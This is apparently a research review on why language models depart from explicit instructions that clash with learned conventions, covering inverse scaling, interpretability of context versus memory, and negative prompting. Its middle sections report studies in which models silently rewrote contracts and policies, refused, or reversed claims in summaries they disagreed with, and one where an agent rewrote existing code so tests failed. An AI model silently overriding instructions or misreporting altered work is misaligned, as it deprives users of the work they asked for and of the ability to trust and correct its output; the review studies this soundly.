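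McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Three of the winning tasks set an instruction against a convention:

- **Redefine** tells the model to redefine π as 462 and asks for its first digit.
- **Memo Trap** asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow".
- **Resisting Correction** asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as "prios" for "priors".

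The score depends on which of two continuations the model considers more likely, such as "heavy" or "fonder", so these tasks measure the odds in the equation directly. On Redefine, the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. (A model might write "fonder" and still go on to end the quote with "heavy", so Memo Trap probably overstates the failures.)

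*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar effect in Python. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the names of the two functions, so the correct way to print the length of `x` becomes `len(print(x))`. Large models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`.

These findings are compatible if a larger model has stronger priors and also responds more strongly to the prompt. Wei and colleagues gave 16 examples of each swapped label, whereas Redefine and Memo Trap give a single instruction. Many examples may overcome a large model's prior when one instruction doesn't. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) offers some support. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four of the contest's eleven tasks once Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM was included. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on those four as well.

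Later results are also mixed. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) assigned new values to physical constants and units, and found that larger models reverted to the memorized values more often. Different prompts changed how often this happened but didn't eliminate it. But some of the paper's questions are ambiguous. One redefines π and asks for the Earth's surface area, and a model could reasonably answer that the planet hasn't changed.

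*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested swapped labels again and found that small models still can't learn them. On two sets of film reviews, about 52% of the models' answers matched the swapped labels, roughly what guessing would give. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

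*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reran the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini with different amounts of thinking. With more thinking, all three got better at repeating sentences with their errors intact. On Redefine, Sonnet 4 improved and the other two stayed about level. The exception was Memo Trap, where Sonnet 4 did worse with thinking on than off, though the OpenAI models improved.

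Size alone doesn't determine how strongly a convention influences a model. The largest model Farajidizaji and Raina tested was much better than the smallest at giving deliberately wrong multiple-choice answers, the reverse of the 2023 results on Redefine. Post-training has changed a great deal since 2023, which could explain some of the difference.

### Three sources of conventions

#### Frequency in pretraining text

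A model that has read far more lowercase text than capitals will presumably favour lowercase, which is Geng and colleagues' suggested explanation for the bias they found. The strongest evidence that exposure in training matters is the link between page views and resistance in Jeripity Venkata's study. Fascendini and colleagues' finding also supports this, since models did worse on altered riddles when they could recite the originals.

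All of this evidence is correlational. Popular subjects differ from obscure ones in other ways, and Jeripity Venkata notes that some of the false answers were implausible, such as a director who had died decades before the series was made. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different shares of ISO and day-first dates, then give them the same instruction.

#### The norms of people who write example answers

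*Inverse IFEval* attributes much of the rigidity it found to annotators' standard formats. The experimental evidence is indirect. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. When they swapped every label in the examples, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, so it largely followed the swapped labels. Flan-PaLM never followed them more often than chance. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that larger models' tendency to correct errors they should have copied was stronger in two series that had been trained using human ratings or preferences.

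Post-training can also weaken a prior. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols instead of words like "positive". This restored the models' ability to follow swapped labels, even though no training examples had swapped labels.

So post-training affects how strongly a model relies on what it already knows. But these studies don't separate the effect of the writers' norms from the other effects of post-training. The model text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions, yet it followed swapped labels well. To isolate the effect of the norms, researchers could give two groups of writers different house styles and train a copy of the same model on each group's answers.

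#### Rewards that tolerate small departures

If a grader gives full marks to a correct answer in the wrong format, training doesn't discourage the usual format. Training also includes many cases where the conventional output comes after an instruction and still earns a reward. In the equation, this raises $P(I \mid c)$ and weakens the instruction.

This source has the least evidence. Ronacher's explanation for the stray fields in Pi's edit tool is of this kind, but it is untested. Fu and colleagues ran the closest experiment, in which they rewarded models for correct maths solutions whether or not they followed any of the prompt's constraints. Compliance fell noticeably in one model but little in three others, and a reward that allows only small departures might do less harm. Training the same model with a strict grader and a lenient one would test this directly.

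### What happens inside the model

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have examined conflicts between the prompt and what a model learned in training. They mostly use facts, because a short prompt can contradict one that the model has certainly learned.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave language models the same false claim worded with different degrees of confidence. One prompt says that the grass is definitely purple, and another says that there is an unverified rumour that it is. Both then ask for the colour of the grass. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the false answer 90% of the time with the confident wording and 14% with the rumour, so the confident wording multiplied the odds of a false answer by about 55.

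To find out how the wording has this effect, they first used prompts with true claims. They averaged the model's activations for confident and for doubtful wording, and the difference between the averages gave them an "authority" direction $s$. They then returned to the false claims and swapped how far each pair of prompts lay along that direction, leaving the rest of the activations alone. For the doubtful prompt, the change is:

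$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

Here $h_L$ is the doubtful prompt's activation, and $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the positions of the confident and doubtful prompts along $s$. The swap was repeated in several layers.

Shih and colleagues report that the swaps reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect of the wording, depending on the model, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. But each figure is the sum of two results, one from the swap into the doubtful prompt and one from the swap into the confident prompt, so complete success in both would score 200%. On average, each swap reproduced 15% to 34% of the effect. The models use this direction when choosing an answer, but most of the effect must come from elsewhere.

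The direction learned from colours also transferred poorly to other questions. It closed only 8.5% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57.4% for a direction learned from those questions. In another test, which used facts about states and countries, confident and doubtful wording could be told apart almost perfectly from the activations, yet changing the activations in any single layer had very little effect on the answers. The same caution applies to the probes that Tan and colleagues used, which may detect information that has little effect on what the model answers.

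*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports a more general finding, that a single vector shifts models between recalling facts and copying from the prompt across 27 types of fact. This needn't contradict Shih and colleagues, because adding a vector can push a model towards one source even if the model doesn't normally use that vector to choose between them.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirms that attention heads, the units that compute a layer's attention weights, play a significant part in whether a model relies on its memory or its prompt. Strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often the model states the true fact. But the paper notes that earlier studies disagree about what each component does. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that heads that favour memory and heads that favour the prompt can switch roles when the conflict between the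 two changes slightly. Turning off a few "memory heads" is therefore unlikely to make a model follow its prompt reliably.

Increasing attention to the prompt looks more promising. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) multiplied the strongest attention score on a supplied passage by ten in three layers, before the model converted its scores into weights. The model then tended to answer from the passage instead of from memory. Li and colleagues' work on constraint attention lacks this kind of direct intervention, although the passage here contained facts, not an instruction.

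Format conventions may work the same way, but this is still a hypothesis. A false claim about grass competes with one remembered word, whereas the instruction "full sentences without bullets" has to hold throughout a file. A model could also handle an instruction about what to do differently from a claim about what is true. Researchers could test this by applying the swap to an open model that only sometimes follows a date rule, exchanging activations between a prompt that produces day-first dates and one that doesn't.

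## When does a model decide that an instruction is wrong, and does it say so?

A model may override an instruction out of habit, or because it concludes that the user has made a mistake or would be better served by something else. For example, a model asked to use day-first dates in a changelog might write 2026-07-17 because that format is so common in its training text, or because it has decided that 03/04/2026 would confuse American readers, and the user couldn't tell which from the changelog alone.

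If models override instructions because they judge them to be wrong, they should do so more often when they disagree. Researchers can test this by keeping the task and the wording fixed and changing only whether the model is likely to object. They can also read the model's reasoning. Neither method shows whether the judgement was correct, and some of the models that Jang and colleagues tested judged a deliberate condition to be a typo.

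### Business documents that models changed

In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear work orders from 12 areas of business, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing an HR policy or updating an internal API (an interface that lets a company's programs exchange data). A model could write what the user asked for, or suggest changes as long as it kept them clearly apart from the main draft. A response that only weakened an instruction without flagging the change still counted as a silent override.

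Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 62 of the 145 prompts (42.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 on 43 (29.7%). The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. Among them, Gemini 4 Neon had the highest rate at 13.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol had 12.4%, and the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%.

The Claude rates are probably a little low, because prompts without a complete result seem to count as compliance. Without those prompts, the rates are 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable. That implies 11 missing results for Opus and 25 for Fable.

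Four areas had especially high rates.

| Area | Two Claude models (%) | Other 13 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8 | 19.9 |
| Human resources | 66.7 | 5.1 |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4 | 6.5 |

With about 12 prompts per area, each Claude figure comes from only about two dozen responses. Still, a cautious professional would worry about liability in these areas, which suggests that the models disagreed with what they were told to write. Habit could also explain some of the changes. If nearly every contract in the training text has a late-payment clause, a model told to leave the clause out might include it without judging whether it is wise.

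AlShikh also challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns. In 49 (75.4%), the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In 13 (20.0%), it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. These admissions are weak evidence about what caused the overrides, because a model may agree with a user who keeps accusing it. Accusing models of changing drafts they had left alone would show how often they admit to edits they didn't make.

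The comparison calls for caution because the figures come from the study's abstract, which doesn't explain who or what scored the responses, and the result depends heavily on the scoring. A strict scorer might count "subject to applicable law" at the end of a clause as a weakened instruction, while a lenient one would accept it. If Claude models add such phrases more often than others do, the scoring rule could account for much of the gap. The differences are far too large to be chance, but a significance test can't show whether the scoring rule favors some models over others.

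AlShikh also appears to have a commercial interest in the result. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, names Waseem AlShikh as its co-founder and chief technology officer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026), Writer promotes its model by comparing it with Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and reports an average score of 0.87 against 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8. The override rates may still be right, but a team choosing between models should wait for someone else to repeat the test, or test the models on a few of its own work orders.

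### Summaries of claims that a model rejects

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, isolated disagreement more carefully. They asked models to summarize documents in one sentence each, using 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the claim presented as the conclusion of a large study. One document in each pair made a claim that models accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other made a claim that models reject, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs.

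A faithful summary reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate note of disagreement. Everything else counted as unfaithful, including softening the claim, adding a correction, refusing, calling the document fiction, and reporting the opposite of what it said. The main measure is the gap between the two versions:

$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{accepted claim}) - P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{rejected claim})$$

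A gap of zero means that a model summarizes claims it rejects as faithfully as claims it accepts. All 22 model versions tested had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, as its summaries were faithful for 99.0% of claims it accepts and 66.7% of claims it rejects. The figures were 99.1% and 78.6% for GPT-4o, and 99.0% and 83.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time on contested political, moral and scientific questions, where models have less settled views.

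So models can write the summary, and whether they do depends on the claim. This doesn't prove that they judge the instruction to be wrong, because "Infants should sleep on their backs" is also the more familiar sentence, and a model could default to it as it might default to an ISO date.

#### What the models wrote in their reasoning

Zahraei and colleagues told the models to think step by step before summarizing, to see how they reached their summaries. A judging model then sorted the reasoning of three of the models into seven classes. The table gives the percentage of responses in each class for documents with rejected claims.

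| What the model did in its reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated the document neutrally | 17.6 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Called the claim false and announced that it would correct or flag it | 11.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Never mentioned making a change | 3.2 | 13.4 | 7.8 |
| Argued that the document was untrustworthy, to justify not reporting it | 65.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
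| Decided that the document was fiction or a thought experiment | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Solved the problem itself and reported its own answer | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Planned to be faithful, then wasn't | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Claude usually argued for overriding the instruction, and did so in 96.7% of responses on claims about social groups. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure or style and then change the claim without comment, which looks more like habit. The models rarely planned to report the claim and then did something else, so their reasoning seldom hid an opposite intention, but GPT-4o's often gave no warning of the change.

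Claude's judgement was partly correct. Zahraei and colleagues had made the documents up, and a reader might suspect a report that a large multi-institution study concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. But Claude also treated true claims as suspect. When told to reason first, it faithfully summarized only 42.4% of the documents whose claims it accepts, down from 99.0% without reasoning. For documents whose claims it rejects, the rate fell from 66.7% to 10.3%.

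Prompting models to reason widened the gap in 17 of the 22 model versions. In Llama 3.1 70B, it grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points, but in four versions of the open model Tülu-3, it shrank. This supports part of the claim that reasoning makes models weigh instructions against what they learned, though the reasoning came from a prompt and not from a thinking mode.

#### How much of this is silent?

Many of the failures that *Emergent Unfaithfulness* describes as silent are visible to the user. On the safety-related documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the rejected claims when it answered directly, and silently reversed only 1.3%. A refusal may be unhelpful, but the user knows about it. One version of Tülu-3 70B reversed 46.9% of the claims, so its users would have believed that the document said the opposite.

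The scoring also penalizes some ordinary caution. When a source presents its claim as proven, phrases such as "according to the document" count as hedging, which is scored as unfaithful. A journalist would use the same phrase about a doubtful study. This matters most in a second test, which used 328 real posts of health misinformation. Seven models answering directly were each unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, but mostly because they softened the claim. Only two of 4,592 responses reversed the claim without saying so.

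#### Where the behaviour comes from

Tülu-3 70B is an open model, so its training stages can be compared. Its gap was 4.2 points after it learned from example answers and 31.2 points after training on preferred answers, in which it learned which of two responses people or graders liked better. The later training made the model override more often without making it any more open about doing so. On safety-related documents, silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

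Safety training explains only part of the effect. Zahraei and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety examples. After training on preferred answers, the gap was 21.8 points with those examples and 20.2 without. Removing them improved faithfulness on safety-related documents by 7.5 points but made it slightly worse on facts and maths.

Changing which answers the training preferred had a much larger effect. Rebuilding the pairs so that the preferred answer was the faithful summary of a rejected claim reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This experiment directly supports the idea that rewards teach models to override instructions about summaries, but that idea is still mostly untested for formats.

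### Objections that models raise, and conflicts they leave out

A model that disagrees can do what the user asked and say that it objects. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) counted how often six models did so. The test used 100 requests for help with something mildly questionable, each with an explicit instruction to keep ethical considerations out of the reasoning. The other five models labelled each response without knowing which model had written it.

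| Model | Complied while openly objecting | Rejected the instruction and withheld the content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

A model with a zero here may still have overridden the instruction silently, by adding ethical considerations to its answer without mentioning the instruction. The judges agreed well on whether a response resisted openly, but poorly on whether the other responses complied fully, complied partly or added the considerations silently. The study can therefore measure open objections much better than silent overrides.

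The resistance had to do with the content of the instructions. When the same models received simple style instructions, each adopted the requested format on at least 18 of 20 prompts. When asked to show the reasoning behind an answer, GPT-5 gave the answer but openly declined to share the reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts. None of the other models ever did this.

Models also fail to mention problems they can identify. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal standing, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, then asked them an ordinary question, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. The models did not mention any tension between the roles in half of their answers, and stated that the roles were incompatible in only 7%. When asked whether the roles were compatible, they raised the conflict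 in 96% of answers.

That question strongly hints at the answer, so 96% isn't a fair target for ordinary replies, but it does show that the models could usually recognize the conflict. In 45% of cases they followed just one role. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35% still leaned to one side, and when the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. Following one role isn't strictly an override, but the user loses the chance to choose, as they would with a silent override.

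### What developers say they want

Developers' published rules cover both when a model should follow instructions and whether it should say so when it doesn't. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Model Spec ranks users' standing preferences, such as a writing style, lowest among instructions.

A ranking of instructions resolves conflicts between them, but it doesn't help when a model thinks a single instruction is a mistake. In that case, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent and context behind the instruction as well as its literal wording.

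In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to flag a plan that seems mistaken, and to respect the final decision of the person it is working for. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should say so. Anthropic considers it dishonest to present a watered-down result as the full one.

By that standard, silently altering a contract is a failure even if the change improves it. If AlShikh's scoring is sound, Anthropic's two newest large models often fail to do what Anthropic says it wants. Zahraei and colleagues' training experiment suggests that this can happen when a developer writes down one norm but trains on preference data that rewards something else.

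### When should a model depart from an instruction?

The strongest argument for giving models latitude is that people give instructions they wouldn't stand by, some of which are slips. If the changelog team writes "dates as DD/MM/YYYY, for example 17/17/2026", a model that copied the example would help nobody, because there is no seventeenth month. Correcting the example is better described as interpreting the instruction than as overriding it, because the team could plausibly have meant only one thing.

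Other instructions were right when someone wrote them but are now out of date. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them.

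These agents did the opposite of overriding an instruction. They followed a written rule that conflicted with the convention around them, and this did damage. Wu attributes this to training that ranks an instruction file above code, because the code reaches the model as tool output. But the agents had no easy way to know that the file was out of date. A team moving from printing to logging would also have a file that disagreed with most of its code, and would want the agent to follow the file.

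Another argument is that a lawful, clear instruction can still harm people who had no say in it. An HR policy governs people other than the person who requested it, and a leaflet on infant sleep may go to parents who never see the conversation.

The first argument for strict compliance is that the person who uses the model's work answers for the result. Suppose a company has agreed to pay a supplier within 30 days, and a model drafting the contract changes this to 60 because that is better for cash flow. Whoever signs the contract will be sending the supplier terms that nobody agreed to. Sixty days may be better in general, but the model had no part in the negotiation and has no information about what the company got in return for 30.

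Checking the draft may not be enough protection. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory scheme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts faced several decisions, each with two defensible options, and the researchers had secretly assigned the agent a random preference for each decision. The analysts followed those preferences on almost all decisions. Later, about half of those surveyed rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's. The study tested advice on open questions, not instructions that an agent changed, but it suggests that people can approve a model's choices without noticing that the model made them.

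Users also need predictable results. A company that sends the same work order a hundred times needs a hundred documents with the same terms. If a model departs from the order only when it judges the terms unwise, its departures will vary with the wording, the model version and chance. That judgement is also unreliable, as Claude's summaries of true claims show. A model that overrides bad instructions will also override some good ones, and the user can't correct those mistakes without knowing about them.

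### Does it help to comply and state the concern separately?

Doing what the user asked and putting any objection in a separate note seems to be a reasonable compromise. The user gets the requested document, keeps control of it, and can still read the objection. AlShikh counts this as compliance, as do Zahraei and colleagues.

Models can point out that an instruction conflicts with the existing code and still follow it. In Wu's study, Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the code in 79 of 80 runs and still followed the file. That was the right behaviour if the team had meant the file to apply, and if not, the team at least knew what to fix. The same agent followed the code once the user had said which should take priority. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code priority, raised the share of choices that followed the code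 from 4.2% to 91.4% across both agents, and every project's tests passed.

An instruction can also accidentally rule out this option. Zahraei and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to report only what the document stated and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". It helped most models but made five of 15 less faithful. Gemma-3 12B had often reported claims about social groups accurately and expressed its disagreement in a separate disclaimer. The new prompt ruled out the disclaimer, and the model's faithfulness on those claims fell by 26.3 points.

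Many automated tasks leave no room for a model to add a note about its concerns. A program that expects a table of dates will fail if it receives a paragraph of concerns, and an agent told to reply in a single sentence breaks that rule by adding a second. The harness then has to provide somewhere else for the note, such as a log or a separate field, and someone has to read it. Users will learn to skip the notes if the model objects to everything, so it should raise only problems that could change the user's mind.

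A note also comes too late if the action can't be undone. An agent that deletes a customer's records and then reports that the instruction looked like a mistake has complied and been honest, but the records are gone. The agent should ask first, or stop and explain if it can't ask. A note is also not enough when the instruction could seriously harm someone else, because a parent who receives only the leaflet won't see a warning addressed to the user. Declining openly protects that parent and, unlike a silent rewrite, leaves the user free to object or go elsewhere.

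For something like the changelog, the separate note is enough. The model can write dates in the form 17/07/2026 throughout and mention in its reply that some readers will read 03/04/2026 as the fourth of March. If the team agrees that this is a problem, it can change the dates in a minute.

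## Does it help to forbid the convention by name?

The main argument for forbidding a convention by name is that a model can interpret a positive instruction as allowing it. Suppose the changelog team asks for entries "in date order" and "in full sentences". A model can follow both instructions and still produce the usual file, a bulleted list with the newest version first and a full sentence in each bullet. Adding "not newest first" and "no bullets" rules out that interpretation.

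The argument is weaker for "oldest entry first", because no newest-first file fits those words. A prohibition there mostly repeats the instruction.

There are three common objections:

- Naming the convention may prompt it. "Don't write 2026-07-17" puts an ISO date in front of the model.
- A ban doesn't say what to do instead. When gpt-oss-120b had to describe 23 foods without bullet points, it wrote a numbered list.
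- No list of bans is complete. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models play the party game Taboo, describing a word without using certain others. The prompt has to forbid every word with the same root as a banned one, as well as the banned words themselves.

### Fonts and colours in web design

Web design is a good test of these objections because models have strong habits there and many alternatives are acceptable. dmwyatt's *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark* gave Claude ten prompts that named a type of page, such as a coffee shop's landing page, but no style. Eight of the ten pages used the font Inter.

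Anthropic's prompts forbid such habits by name. Rajasekaran (2025), in *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, advises developers to "call out common defaults" and supplies a prompt that rules out Inter, Roboto, Arial and purple gradients on white. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) recommends putting the same prompt in a skill file, and reports that results improve immediately when Claude is told to avoid Inter and Roboto. As evidence, both guides include screenshots of pages made with and without their prompts. But the main prompt also asks for animation, layered backgrounds and a consistent theme, so the screenshots can't show how much the bans contributed.

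The prompt ends with a second warning, that Claude still tends to converge on common choices such as the font Space Grotesk. Anthropic explains that this can happen even when the instructions explicitly rule out certain patterns. It is what we would expect if a ban removes one option and leaves the model's other preferences alone. The probability of any other font $f$ then becomes:

$$P(f \mid \text{not Inter}) = \frac{P(f)}{1 - P(\text{Inter})}$$

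As a made-up example, suppose a model chooses the font Inter 80% of the time, Space Grotesk 12% and everything else 8%. If a ban on Inter always works, the model chooses Space Grotesk $0.12 / 0.20$, or 60%, of the time. Most of the pages still look alike, though they no longer look like the old default.

Newer models have new defaults. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model favours cream backgrounds, terracotta accents and serif fonts such as Fraunces and Playfair. Telling it "don't use cream" tends to make it switch to another fixed palette instead of varying its choices. So Anthropic reports the problem the second objection predicts, for both fonts and colours, but gives no figures for either.

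Lists of approved choices go out of date too. Rajasekaran's guide recommended Playfair Display and Fraunces as alternatives to Inter, and both now belong to the style that Anthropic wants developers to avoid. One prompt in the guide recommends Space Grotesk, while another warns against it.

Anthropic says two approaches work reliably on Opus 4.8. One is to specify a concrete alternative. Its example gives five exact colour codes, a four-pixel corner radius and a square, angular typeface. The other is to have the model propose four different visual directions and let the user pick one before it builds anything. Neither depends on a ban, but in the same guide Anthropic also recommends combining its other advice with a short prompt that begins "NEVER use generic AI-generated aesthetics" and lists the familiar fonts.

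The prompt for Anthropic's design tool also combines the two, according to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. It lists fonts to avoid and gives defaults for when nothing else determines the style: Helvetica, whites with a colour saturation below 0.02 and at most two accent colours.

OpenAI uses even more prohibitions. Fioca, Gillespie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* that when a prompt leaves the design open, models often fall back on patterns that were common in training. Their skill file for OpenAI's coding agent has a list headed "Reject These Failures", which includes grids of generic cards, and a longer list of "Beautiful Defaults", such as a large edge-to-edge image and no more than two typefaces.

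OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions*, written for the later GPT-5.5, often put the replacement next to the ban. For example, page sections must be full-width bands, not floating cards. The instructions also limit four colour families: purple, beige and cream, dark blue, and brown and orange. Before finishing, the model must check the page's colours and revise them if one of these families dominates.

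Neither OpenAI guide mentions that a model told only what to avoid may switch to another default. OpenAI may have built its list of four palettes by banning each new default as it appeared, but it doesn't explain how it chose them. The final colour check would catch a switch from purple to cream, but not a switch to a palette that isn't on the list.

### What the companies advise about wording

Anthropic's general advice seems to contradict its design prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises developers to describe the output they want rather than the output they don't want. For example, it suggests replacing a ban on markdown with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". Anthropic gave the same advice, with the same example, for its Claude 4 models in 2025.

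The sample prompts in Anthropic's own guide are less strict, pairing a description of the desired output with a ban on the usual alternative. The prompt for reducing markdown includes a request for complete paragraphs, then "DO NOT use ordered lists" with two exceptions, and later "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". The prompt for plain-text maths forbids LaTeX, a notation for typesetting equations, and then lists the characters to use for division, multiplication and exponents.

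Another example in the guide improves a ban by explaining it, without saying what to write instead. It replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can apply that reason to cases the ban doesn't mention, such as arrows or emoji, which the engine may also be unable to pronounce. Giving a reason therefore partly answers the objection that no list of bans is complete.

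Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* similarly warns that a broad ban such as "do not infer" can make the model avoid even basic logic and arithmetic. It suggests instead telling the model to calculate and deduce strictly from the supplied text, then adding a narrower ban on outside information. The guide also recommends putting prohibitions at the end of a complex request, because the model may ignore them if they come too early.

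The two OpenAI guides don't say whether positive or negative wording works better. None of the three companies publishes measurements comparing the two alongside this advice, so the advice is best treated as the experience of people who have tried many prompts on their own models.

### Does naming a word make a model more likely to use it?

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested bans on single words in one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", each had one natural answer and asked for exactly one word. Rana ran each prompt with and without a line such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." With the ban in place, Rana drew 16 answers to every prompt, 40,000 in all.

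Let $P_0$ be the probability that the model gives the forbidden word when nothing forbids it. Rana fitted this curve to the violations:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76P_0}}$$

It rises from about 5% when $P_0$ is 0 to about 45% when $P_0$ is 1. The table shows the rates that Rana observed.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban (%) |
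|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9 |

So bans fail most often against the strongest habits, as the odds account predicts. But in the last group, the model would otherwise have used the word at least 80% of the time, so a failure rate of 43.9% is still a large improvement. Individual prompts varied widely around these averages.

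Rana also found that, under the ban, the forbidden word was still the model's most likely answer to 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The ban had made the word more likely in 27.2% of these failures, compared with 12.8% of the successes. In 39.9% of the failures it lowered the word's probability noticeably but not enough, and in the remaining 32.9% it made little difference. Naming a word can therefore make the model more likely to use it, but most failures have another cause.

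Rana's averages also show the overall effect of a ban, though Rana doesn't calculate it. In the top group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in the 465 successes and 0.19 in the 438 failures:

$$\frac{465 \times 0.90 + 438 \times 0.19}{903} \approx 0.56$$

In the bottom group, the ban lowered the probability by 0.02 in 942 successes and raised it by 0.41 in 62 failures, for an overall increase of less than 0.01. On average, the ban helped a great deal when the model was likely to use the word, but not at all when the model was unlikely to use it.

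Rana's choice of prompts may explain the failures in the bottom group. Rana used only prompts for which a stronger model confirmed that the forbidden word was the best answer, even if Qwen rarely gave it. Naming the word in the ban may therefore have given Qwen a good answer that it wouldn't otherwise have produced. A team that forbids ISO dates doesn't have this problem, because the model has already learned them.

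The test is also harder to comply with than a formatting rule. If "Paris" is forbidden, no correct one-word answer remains, whereas a model told not to write ISO dates can still write day-first ones. Rana suggests leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction, such as by asking for "only general geographic terms", but leaves the comparison to future work. All the results come from one small model that is now old.

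#### The white bear

People told not to think of a white bear may think of it more, which psychologists call ironic rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports the same effect in language models, which became more likely to output a word after being told not to mention it. Adding semantic distractors produced the strongest rebound, while simple repetition suppressed the word best.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested for rebound inside models by measuring how well a concept could be recovered from their activations. Concepts were easiest to recover after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress them, and much harder when the prompt left them out. The researchers didn't consistently find a full rebound, which would make a forbidden concept easier to recover than one the prompt only mentions.

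The two studies measure different things, so they can both be right. Banning a concept can leave it weaker inside the model than a plain mention would, yet still make it appear in the output more often than if the prompt had never raised it. A prompt writer chooses between banning the convention and not mentioning it. Banning an unusual format could introduce an idea that wouldn't otherwise have come up, but banning ISO dates introduces little, especially if the changelog is already full of them.

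### How well do models understand "not"?

A ban also depends on the model handling negation correctly, and models still make mistakes with it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" to questions, and recent open and closed models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model asked what is *not* the capital of Spain may say "Madrid".

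Their analysis of the models' internals is also relevant to web design. Some components suppress the original answer, while others promote a favourite from the same category, such as "Paris". If bans on design choices work the same way, a model told not to use Inter would be pushed towards one favourite replacement, which fits what Anthropic reports. But they tested questions with factual answers, not design choices, and no one has shown that the same components choose fonts.

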